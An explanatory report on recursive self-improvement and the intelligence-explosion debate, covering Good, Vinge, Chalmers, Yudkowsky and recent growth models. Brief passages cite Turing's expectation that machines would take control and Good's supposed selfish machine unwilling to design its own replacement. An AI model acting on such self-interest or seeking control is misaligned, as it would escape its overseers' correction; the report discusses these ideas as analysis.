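# Machines that design smarter machines: would they break the pattern of technological progress?

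## Sagan's question and the two answers to it

Recursive self-improvement means artificial intelligence (AI) systems doing work that makes later AI systems better at that same work, to any degree and with or without human help. People have disagreed since the early days of electronic computers about how this would affect the pace of invention. Some expect technology to begin accelerating itself, which no earlier technology has done. Others expect progress to follow the old pattern, with many small improvements adding up. In *Pale Blue Dot*, a book about the exploration of the planets, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) asked, "What happens when smart machines are able to manufacture smarter machines?"

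The sentence closes a paragraph on the computers of the day. Sagan wrote that they could do mathematics that no unaided human could do, beat world champions at checkers and grandmasters at chess, speak and understand English, write presentable stories and music, learn from their mistakes, and pilot ships, aircraft and spacecraft. They were also getting smaller, faster and cheaper. He overstated how well the programs of 1994 handled language and fiction, but his point depended only on the trend. He compared the intellectual uniqueness of humans to an island, and scientific advance to a tide that comes a little further up the beach each year.

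The paragraph comes from "The Great Demotions", a chapter about human vanity in which Sagan described the history of science as a series of retreats. People gave up the belief that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, then claimed that place for the Sun, then for the galaxy, and then claimed that humans had been created separately from the animals. One of the later claims was that humans, whatever their ancestry, are at least the most intelligent beings there are. Sagan countered it with the possibility of intelligent life elsewhere, which he thought likely but admitted nobody had found. He then made a related point about machines, that even if nothing smarter than humans exists yet, humans may be able to build it.

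So Sagan used the question to challenge human pride and did not answer it. He goes straight on to the anthropic principle (the argument, in its strong form, that the laws of nature are as they are so that humans could arise), and the book's index lists only those two pages under artificial intelligence. But the paragraph contains both views that people have since argued over. The tide that gains a little ground each year represents steady progress, while the closing question allows that something else might begin once the machines do the building.

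### Manufacturing, designing and self-change

Sagan's verb was "manufacture", and taken literally it describes something machines have long done. Machine tools cut parts for other machine tools, and robots help assemble robots. Such a factory can make many machines, even copies of its own equipment, but each is only as good as the plans the factory works from, so manufacturing alone doesn't make the machines smarter.

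For the new machine to be smarter, somebody or something has to improve the plans. A program that finds a better computer chip layout does part of this work, as does an AI system that finds a better way to train the next one. In these cases the designer is separate from what it designs, so the old system can stay unchanged while its successor overtakes it.

A system can also change itself. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, made this idea fairly exact by defining learning for an organisation that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it. The organisation learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying is itself a procedure, which Good called type II, and the organisation may learn to improve that one too, "and so on". A chess program that adjusts the value it puts on a bishop is learning in the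 ordinary sense. If it also gets better at making such adjustments, it is learning at the second level. A machine that rewards itself for improvements must have some way to recognise them, which Good saw as a practical difficulty. He could give a measure for simple cases, such as sorting points that fall into clusters, but said it was hard to provide one for more general material.

A machine can improve itself without designing a successor. In a later essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good supposed that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better machine to replace it. His remedy was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

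Most of the present debate is about machines designing other machines, despite the word "self" in "recursive self-improvement". Today's AI systems ordinarily keep the same inner settings while they work, and they help improve the next system. The definition at the head of this section covers that case, even if the system does only a small part of the work alongside human engineers.

### Earlier versions of the question

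The worry about machines outgrowing their makers is older than computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler published a letter, "Darwin among the Machines", under the name Cellarius in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler described machines as a kind of mechanical life that was constantly evolving and suggested that they might one day replace humans as the dominant species. It is unclear how seriously he meant this. He later worked the material into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

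Around 1951, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up the subject in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He proposed learning as the mechanism, where Butler had proposed evolution. A timeline of early ideas about the risks of AI in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) summarises the talk as an account of how intelligent computers might learn and improve their abilities. It quotes Turing's conclusion that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

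I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied the step that Sagan's question depends on, in which the machine does the designing. His earliest full statement of it was a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed the following June, although most writers quote him from 1965. He said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could put it to work designing a better one. At that point, he said, an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work any more. He said that whether the result was a utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

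He also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a certain critical size, which would leave very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. So he favoured work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

By 1962 Good had added stages to the argument. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and then, for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. There would then, he wrote, "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". In a note to the essay,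 he defined "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. The note also cites a remark he made in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1951.

The famous version of the argument is in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The paper carries a 1965 copyright, but the text is somewhat older. According to Good's own note on its history, reproduced in the blog post flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he gave the talks behind it in October 1962 and January 1963,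 finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964.

Good applied "clearly" and "unquestionably" to the claim that if such a machine exists, the explosion follows. He was less certain that the machine would be built. In 1958 he thought it more likely than not that people would build a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years, and guessed that if they did, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the whole development. In the same essay he said that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were merely very useful for retrieving information and similar work. He thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling. The guessed dates passed without the machine, which has no bearing on whether an explosion would follow if one were built.

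### The two answers

One answer to Sagan is that machines able to design better machines would break the pattern of technological progress. In every earlier case, people did the inventing. Steam engines made people more productive, and some of those people went on to build better steam engines, but no steam engine ever designed one. An AI system that does AI research would help improve AI itself, creating a feedback loop. According to this answer, each generation of systems would do more or better research than the last, so the next would arrive sooner or improve by more, and in time the acceleration would no longer depend on adding people or money.

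The other answer, the incremental view, is that machines that help design machines continue the old pattern of many small improvements. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and AI systems extend that practice. On this view, research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so harder problems offset the advantage of better researchers. It also holds that human experts will keep supplying what the machines lack, and that a system can improve itself only so far. Progress may be fast, and may even speed up for a time, but it will still depend on how much people put into it.

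### How developers make an AI model

Good imagined an engineer drawing up plans for a machine. Today's AI systems are made differently, and judging either answer requires knowing roughly how. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers write a procedure to find the weights instead of choosing them by hand.

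The main part of that procedure, training, starts with a huge collection of text, program code and other material. The training program feeds the model a passage and has it predict the next word fragment. It compares the prediction with what comes next and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. For a large model, it repeats this over trillions of fragments, using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. To predict text well, the model has to learn a good deal, including grammar, facts and ways of working through a problem.

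Developers then train the model further on tasks. People write examples of good answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the marking. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result against a known answer or runs the code through tests, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. I. J. Good's 1962 essay described a similar process, in which a machine would be trained like a baby, first by demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement, then by talking to it.

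Besides these large runs, researchers do many smaller ones. They first test an idea, such as a different network structure, mixture of data or rule for shifting the weights, on a small model and measure the result. Many ideas fail, and some work on a small model but fail on a large one, so researchers repeat promising experiments at several sizes before they commit to an expensive run. The ideas that still work at large sizes raise algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new method needs 500 chips to achieve what used to take 1,000 chips the same time, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. So when an AI system "designs a smarter machine", it mostly finds a better recipe and tests it.

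Once training ends, the finished model is a file of numbers. A developer can load copies of it on as many chips as are available, and each copy uses computing power for every fragment of text it produces. A copy with access to tools can run programs, read files and start other jobs, which lets it carry out tasks with many steps. It can then do part of the work that produced it, such as writing code for experiments, making up new training problems, grading another model's answers, or checking results for anything odd.

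### What the research uses up

AI research draws on five inputs. The first is researchers, who decide what is worth trying, notice when a result is wrong and choose which ideas get the expensive runs. The next three are computing power, or "compute", for experiments, for training, and for running AI workers, which are copies of finished models that do research tasks. The fifth is data, which includes ordinary text, human judgements of answers, problems with checkable solutions, and a growing amount of material written by earlier models.

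These inputs differ in how quickly they can be increased. A person takes decades to grow up and train, while a laboratory with spare chips can start another thousand copies of a model the same day. But all three uses of compute draw largely on the same stock of chips, and a chip running an AI worker can't run an experiment at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory owns 100,000 chips and gives 50,000 to training, 30,000 to experiments and 20,000 to AI workers. If it doubles the workers without buying chips or cutting training, experiments drop to 10,000 chips, and twice as many workers share a third of the experimental capacity. To avoid this, the laboratory can buy more chips or find methods that need fewer. If it buys more, Sagan's verb applies literally, because somebody has to manufacture the chips in factories that take years to build.

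## What would count as a break in technological progress

People who expect smarter machines to break the pattern of progress mean different things by a break. Some mean that progress would become faster. Others mean that it would keep accelerating by itself, or that a growth curve would rise towards infinity before a fixed date. Others mean that humans would no longer do the inventing, or that nobody could predict what the world would be like. Some of these events could happen without the others, so evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

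### Changes in the growth rate

If a measure of some technology improves by 10% a year, the gains get bigger every year because each is a tenth of a larger number, but the growth rate stays the same. This is exponential growth, and it can continue for decades without any break in the pattern. In a one-time speed-up, the growth rate rises to a higher level and stays there. In self-sustaining acceleration, the growth rate keeps rising even though the outside inputs (researchers, computing power and money) don't grow.

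| Pattern | Growth in years 1 to 5 | Level after year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 161 |
| One-time speed-up | 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 209 |
| Rising growth rate | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 360 |

The rising rates in the last row are not enough to show that an acceleration is self-sustaining. A laboratory might achieve them by doubling its staff and chips every year, and the acceleration would then end when the doubling did. A short record can also mislead. If a speed-up arrives in stages, with annual rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 30%, its first three years look like the start of an acceleration that never stops.

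An acceleration can also sustain itself for a while and then run out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and describe two ways it could happen. First, there may be little room left for improvement. If the programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip are already 50% efficient, AI systems can at most double their efficiency. Second, AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that stage to $25 million, then $10 million, then $1 million lowers the total to $75 million, then $60 million, then $51 million, but the total can't fall below $50 million.

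In a mathematical model, a finite-time singularity is growth that passes every finite level before a fixed date. Suppose a system doubles its abilities in 12 months, doubles them again in 6, then in 3, then in 1.5, and so on. The model then fits infinitely many doublings into 24 months. By contrast, a growth rate that climbs by ten percentage points a year would reach 500% a year by year 50, but the level would still be finite then and in every later year. In a 2019 chapter, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones called growth with an endlessly climbing rate a "Type I" explosion and growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date "Type II". Cunningham (2026) quotes them in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a collection of such terms.

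Nobody could observe an infinite level of anything, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, doubts that anyone working on models that predict one expects it to happen. Modellers generally assume that reality will depart from the curve before the singularity, the date at which the curve becomes infinite. Ord thinks such a model can still be good if it fits a substantial stretch of progress better than an exponential does.

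### Who does the inventing, and who can foresee it

None of these patterns depends on who does the work. I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Humans would stop being the inventors only if machines took over everything from choosing the problem to checking the result.

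Machines could take over research from humans in stages. The analyst Ajeya Cotra named three in April 2026. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep a field going with no humans in it. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the field more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed it up. Cunningham and colleagues define the "automatability" of research and development (R&D) as the point where AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. They add that companies might still employ people even then, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

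Humans could also stop doing the research without progress accelerating. Suppose a laboratory run entirely by AI systems improved its products by 10% a year, the same rate as under human staff. Humans would no longer be developing the technology, for the first time in history, but the growth figures would be unchanged. Progress could also accelerate while humans still do some of the research, because self-sustaining acceleration requires only that the number of human researchers stays constant, not that it falls to zero.

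In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, "a point where our old models must be discarded". He compared it with the rise of humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines doing this at far higher speeds would be as great a departure from humans as humans were from animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to notice that the future was becoming hard to foresee. They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now found that their most careful extrapolations soon ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

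Vinge's singularity has little in common with the mathematical one beyond the name. A model with a finite-time singularity gives a date for it, whereas Vinge expected models to fail. He wrote of an "exponential runaway", which does not require any quantity to become infinite. He also noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" decades earlier, apparently to describe ordinary technical progress, but Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential.

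Unpredictability is a poor test of whether a break has happened, because it depends on who is predicting and how far ahead. Nobody in 1800 could have described the telephones and electric lighting of 1900, yet that century is a standard example of progress by accumulated human invention. Vinge's wall is better treated as a possible result of a break.

He also considered how the singularity might fail to come. If human brains were far more powerful than most researchers believed, he wrote, people might be unable to automate the design work needed to improve hardware further. Computer hardware would then level off in the early 2000s at a very high standard, bringing both a golden age and "an end of progress". That would also break the old pattern, so the incremental view could be wrong if progress stalls as well as if it accelerates sharply.

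### Terms with several meanings

Most of the terms in Cunningham's collection, which runs from Good's essay to June 2026, never spread beyond the publication that coined them. "Recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" came into wider use, and authors now use them for different events. "Singularity" can mean Vinge's wall or a curve that reaches infinity. The economist William Nordhaus used it in 2021 for economic growth of more than 20% a year.

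The meanings of "recursive self-improvement" differ most in how much the machine must do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI who popularised the phrase, meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reads him more strictly, as discussing a system that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, which AI systems that do AI research need not do.

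Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, whom Cunningham quotes, wrote in June 2026 that the phrase means a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. In his newsletter that month, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity gains of AI laboratories begin to compound. Ord uses the phrase very broadly, including for cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

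The word "self" is also ambiguous. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from general AI to superintelligence, gives the word a purely structural meaning, that the process of improvement feeds into itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes at least four activities that researchers call simply "self-improvement": a model revising an answer it has just given, a model training on material it wrote, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with tools) rewriting its own code, and a system conducting AI research.

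Suppose AI systems write four-fifths of a laboratory's code, people choose every experiment, and progress continues at its old pace. This is recursive self-improvement as Ord uses the term, but not as Favaro and Clark use it. Agreeing on a definition would not show whether progress is about to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the confusion by using narrower terms. Besides automatability, they define three. A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, which they say is arguably true of most technologies. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI systems can accelerate progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. An intelligence explosion occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

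They also give a test for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. It measures how much faster new improvements arrive when efficiency is 1% higher and outside inputs stay constant, counting every route by which efficiency feeds back into research. If improvements arrive more than 1% faster, the growth rate rises. If they arrive exactly 1% faster, growth stays exponential, and if they arrive less than 1% faster, growth slows down.

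This report uses "feedback loop" and "self-sustaining acceleration" as Cunningham and colleagues define them. It uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, following Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues use that term for growth to infinity, which "finite-time singularity" already covers. "Recursive self-improvement" has Ord's broad sense, which doesn't specify how fast or how far the process goes.

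An intelligence explosion is different from self-sustaining acceleration. If the growth rate rose from 10% to 10.1% to 10.2% with constant inputs, the acceleration would be self-sustaining, but nobody would call it an explosion. Chan and colleagues hold that an explosion driven by software alone does require self-sustaining acceleration. Their definition alone seems looser, though, because a laboratory that suddenly worked 24 times faster would finish two years of research in a month, even if its pace never rose again. They admit that a precise definition is tricky and leave it to future work.

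The incremental view allows for feedback loops and one-time speed-ups, even large ones. It conflicts with self-sustaining acceleration, unless the acceleration turns out to be brief.

### Tools that helped make better tools

People have long used tools to make better tools, and some of the older cases come surprisingly close to what the definitions describe.

Iron Age smiths shaped iron with iron hammers and tongs, and miners dug ore with iron picks. Better iron made better tools, which helped people produce more iron. The tools did physical work that bare hands could not, but they ran on human muscle, and people came up with all the ideas, such as hardening iron with carbon and, much later, smelting it with coke instead of charcoal.

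Machine tools such as lathes make parts for one another. Once they have a power supply, they do nearly all the cutting, and the accuracy of each machine affects the accuracy of the machines it helps make. In a screw-cutting lathe, a master screw guides the cutter, so a flaw in the master screw reappears in every screw the lathe cuts. Without correction, such errors would pass from one generation of machines to the next, so engineers had to find ways to remove them.

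Joseph Whitworth, a nineteenth-century British engineer, promoted a way to make metal plates flatter than anything already in the workshop. A worker compares three plates in pairs and scrapes away the high spots until every pair fits. Two plates can fit each other perfectly and still be curved, with one bulging into the hollow of the other, but three plates can all fit one another only if all are flat. People produced the extra accuracy by hand, using a method people had devised, and it carried over to later machines.

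A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can carry out. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate itself. Timothy Hart and Michael Levin did this for the programming language Lisp at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1962.

Suppose programmers add a technique to a compiler that makes the programs it translates run 20% faster. They translate the new compiler's code with the old compiler, then translate it again with the compiler that results. The compiler itself now runs 20% faster. Another pass produces an identical program, because the compiler applies the same techniques as before. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this as a check. They have GCC compile itself repeatedly and compare the last two copies, which should match. Although the compiler does all the work of translating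 itself, it gains 20% once and then nothing more until somebody thinks of another technique.

Computer chips have the strongest loop of these four. A modern chip contains billions of transistors, too many to place by hand. Engineers describe in code what the chip should do. Design software then places nearly all the transistors and wires and does much of the checking, including simulating the chip before a factory makes it. Faster chips can run more powerful design software, an example Chan and colleagues also use. People decide what the chip is for, choose how its main parts fit together, write the design software and develop the manufacturing process, though AI systems have begun to help with some of this.

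That loop accompanied decades of exponential growth, but the growth needed more and more people. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growth steady. With constant effort, growth would have slowed, so the chip industry fails the test for self-sustaining acceleration by a wide margin.

All four cases are feedback loops, and each sped up at times. None is known to have accelerated without growing inputs, so none was a finite-time singularity or anything like an explosion. In every case people remained the inventors. By Vinge's test, chips were not a break, because they improved so regularly that manufacturers could plan years ahead. The cases count as recursive self-improvement if the term covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, but Cunningham and colleagues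 observe that such a broad definition could apply to almost any technology in history. In this report the term requires AI systems, so it covers chip design only where AI does some of the designing.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, appealed to the same kind of history in November 2026, when he argued in a personal capacity against bans on using AI to improve AI. He calls it "weak recursion" when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. His examples include iron, as well as railways, which carried the equipment and materials for laying more track. He considers this the normal way for technology to develop, and weak only by comparison. He thinks it could still raise AI capabilities over the following year or so faster than anything has yet.

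In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened, even if the human brain counts as a technology, because people pass on knowledge to their children but do not design their children's brains. He saw ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies but almost none of strong recursion, partly because human researchers probably still specify many of the tasks that AI systems perform. By his definitions, iron tools, machine tools, compilers and chip design software are all examples of weak recursion. A compiler, for instance, translates all of its successor's code but does not plan its successor's development.

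Chan and colleagues compared AI with older technologies about two months before Ball did, and their account bears directly on his argument. They agree that past technologies had feedback loops, but suggest that AI may differ in how much it contributes to producing its next generation. As AI systems replace people in more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the research.

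How much a faster machine speeds up a project depends on the machine's share of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with one task following another, and a machine that does some of the tasks becomes ten times faster. If its tasks used to take 10 days, the project now takes 91. If they took 90 days, the project takes 19, and if the machine does everything, it takes 10. Even if the machine's part took no time at all, the project would still take 90 days in the first case and 10 in the second, because people need that long for their part. The machine's share can rise gradually, as Chan and colleagues expect, but the limit that human work imposes disappears only when the share reaches 100%. So Ball has reason to treat full autonomy as special, even if the approach to it is smooth.

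It may be hard to notice when AI crosses Ball's line. In an earlier post, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he expected that the automation of AI research would not be a single recognisable event and would happen almost entirely out of public view.

Crossing the line would not necessarily make progress accelerate. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but asks whether even a fully autonomous process would lead to runaway progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold for this at the point where a small gain in research ability raises further research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work, whatever the system's level of intelligence. A machine might take one year to design a successor 10% better than itself, that successor might take two years to achieve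 the next 10%, and the one after it might take four. Progress would then be slowing down even though every step was strong recursion.

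## The argument that each generation of machines would speed up the next

I. J. Good thought it obvious that a machine better than any human at designing machines would set off an explosion. He got from the machine to the explosion in a single sentence, which leaves out some of the steps. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than any human at every intellectual activity.
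2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. If humans designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine would also be a better designer, so it could design a better one still, and each machine in the series would go on to do so.
5. The improvements would not shrink from one machine to the next, and they would not take longer and longer to make.
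6. So machine intelligence would rise explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good stated the first two steps, and the third follows from them. The fourth is a little weak, because he wrote only that the machine "could" design better ones, and the selfish machine that Good (1962) had imagined might not want to. He gave no argument for the fifth step.

The fifth step matters a great deal. Suppose the first machine scores 100 for ability and every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. After 50 generations the score is about 11,700. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the score never reaches 122. If the gain is 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), it shrinks more slowly and the score has no ceiling, but doubling it takes more than 600 generations. Steps 1 to 4 hold in all three cases, because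 every machine designs a better one. Only the steady 10% gain produces anything like an explosion, and even then the generations must be short, since 50 generations of ten years each would take five centuries.

### Chalmers's version

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out a stricter form of the argument, using three levels of ability. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that AI will arrive before long (roughly, within centuries), that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than the claim that years of progress will fit into months.

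Chalmers argued that people who reach AI by an "extendible" method can reach AI+ by improving that method. A method is extendible if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not give smarter children. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible.

The move from AI+ to AI++ depends on Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which is that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers called the thesis the key issue in a later paper, quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). The thesis supplies most of Good's fifth step,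 but it leaves open how long each generation takes.

Chalmers offered some support for the thesis by pointing out that fairly small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, and an average person of his time designed nothing comparable. If that holds generally, a 10% gain in ability might even lead to a next gain of more than 10%. But Turing was working when the idea of a computer was new, and an equally gifted person today has to look for something harder to invent. The philosopher David Thorstad later made a similar objection to the thesis.

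It is also unclear what the 10% measures, since nobody has a way to measure intelligence in general. Chalmers tried to avoid needing one by requiring only that some capacity help a system create successors with more of the same capacity, and that the abilities people care about rise along with it. Programming skill might meet the first condition but not the second, if machines that programmed better were no better at medicine or law.

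Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. He mentioned disasters, disinclination (nobody wants to go on) and active prevention, as when governments forbid the work. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because if the gains shrank even though every machine tried its hardest, the proportionality thesis would be false. So somebody can accept all of his exceptions and still think he leaves the main question open.

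### What is different about machine researchers

Good and Chalmers mostly pictured a series of single machines, each smarter than the last, while Chan and colleagues describe a workforce of AI systems that increases the amount of research a company can do. In their account, this research produces better AI systems, which increase the company's research capacity again. They concentrate on advances in software, by which they mean data, algorithms, code and ways of running research. A company can use an improved model in the next round of research almost immediately, but it usually has to wait years for better hardware, which depends on factories and construction.

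Much of the argument depends on how this workforce would differ from a human one. First, a company can copy it. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips one leading developer already has could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI systems reach expert level at running costs similar to today's.

OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the estimate of 20 million researchers. They allow for the 500,000 being ten times too low or too high, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

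That range leaves out some possible errors. The calculation moves all of those chips to research, although OpenAI uses them to serve its customers. The 500,000 tokens are also what the models used, whether or not the result matched an expert's. Still, even if the bottom of the range were a hundred times too high, there would be 20,000 machine researchers, more than the companies have now. The number of workers is therefore one of the safer parts of the argument. It is much less certain that they would be experts, or that so many could find useful work with few chips left for experiments.

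Machine researchers can also work faster. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument that requires machines to become faster but not cleverer. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computer chips, and human-level AI systems running on those chips then take over the design work. The next doubling takes the AI systems two years of their own time, but they are running twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. The weak point of the example is that everything else involved in making a chip, such as building the factory, must speed up as well.

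A third difference is that an improved model can replace every copy of the old one at once. Human researchers pass on what they know by teaching, which takes years and has to be repeated for every student. A laboratory can load the new model wherever the old one was running. If the new model needs half as many chips to do the same work, the laboratory can also run twice as many copies.

Chan and colleagues use this last effect for their second estimate. They say that if AI systems did all the research, efficiency gains at today's pace would make the workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They base this on a finding that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A hundredfold fall takes a little over two years at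 the slowest rate and about eight months at the fastest. Some of the fall came from better hardware, as they acknowledge, so software alone would need longer. But the estimate assumes no acceleration, and the next hundredfold increase would come sooner if the larger workforce found improvements faster.

Some improvements reduce the compute needed to run a model, which plainly allows more copies to work at once. Others reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level, so the same chips can produce a more capable one. Chan and colleagues assume that these training gains also raise the effective number of researchers in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It may understate the effect, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one genius does. In that case, a smarter model would add more than a proportional increase in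 copies.

Finally, the machines' share of the work can grow. Chan and colleagues think this may set AI apart from older feedback loops such as chip design. They also think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because nearly all of it happens on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and a company that automates it gains a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know their own work best and have the most data about it.

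To show that a larger workforce would matter, proponents imagine the reverse. If there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that ten times more researchers would speed up progress by as much. A laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its staff would drop projects it considers important, but if it grew tenfold, it would add projects it had not thought worth doing.

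### Putting intelligence back into intelligence

Yudkowsky's argument is about smarter minds more than larger numbers of them. The central issue for him is "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a mind gains for the intelligence it puts in. A company can put its profits into new machinery and earn larger profits. Similarly, a mind might use its thinking to make itself larger, faster or better organised, and then think better about the next improvement.

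According to Yudkowsky, agriculture, science and computers each gave people more resources for making further discoveries, but nobody could use those resources to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or improve the brain's basic procedures. Economic history therefore shows how fast progress goes when the inventors stay much the same. Since an AI system could also use its resources to improve itself, he expects its growth to be sharply faster than anything in the human record.

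This is a good reason not to assume that an AI-driven economy would grow at the old rate. It is a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because being able to reinvest in something doesn't guarantee a good return. For evidence about the return, Yudkowsky turned to human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and more ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, as it should have if brains became exponentially harder to improve as they got better. Large gains in what these creatures could do kept arriving without exponentially more evolution.

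Yudkowsky calls this short version "incredibly oversimplified", though he reaches roughly the same conclusion in a longer one. The evidence counts against the idea that increasing intelligence becomes steeply harder well below the human level, but it gives little information about the levels above. Time is also only a rough measure of how much work natural selection did, since populations and the advantages of a larger brain changed along the way. Yudkowsky devotes a section to another problem, which is selection bias. Only a species whose ancestors became intelligent can study how it happened, so the record might make evolving intelligence look easy even if it is rare.

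He used the first nuclear reactor to show why the size of the return matters so much, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, k reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later.

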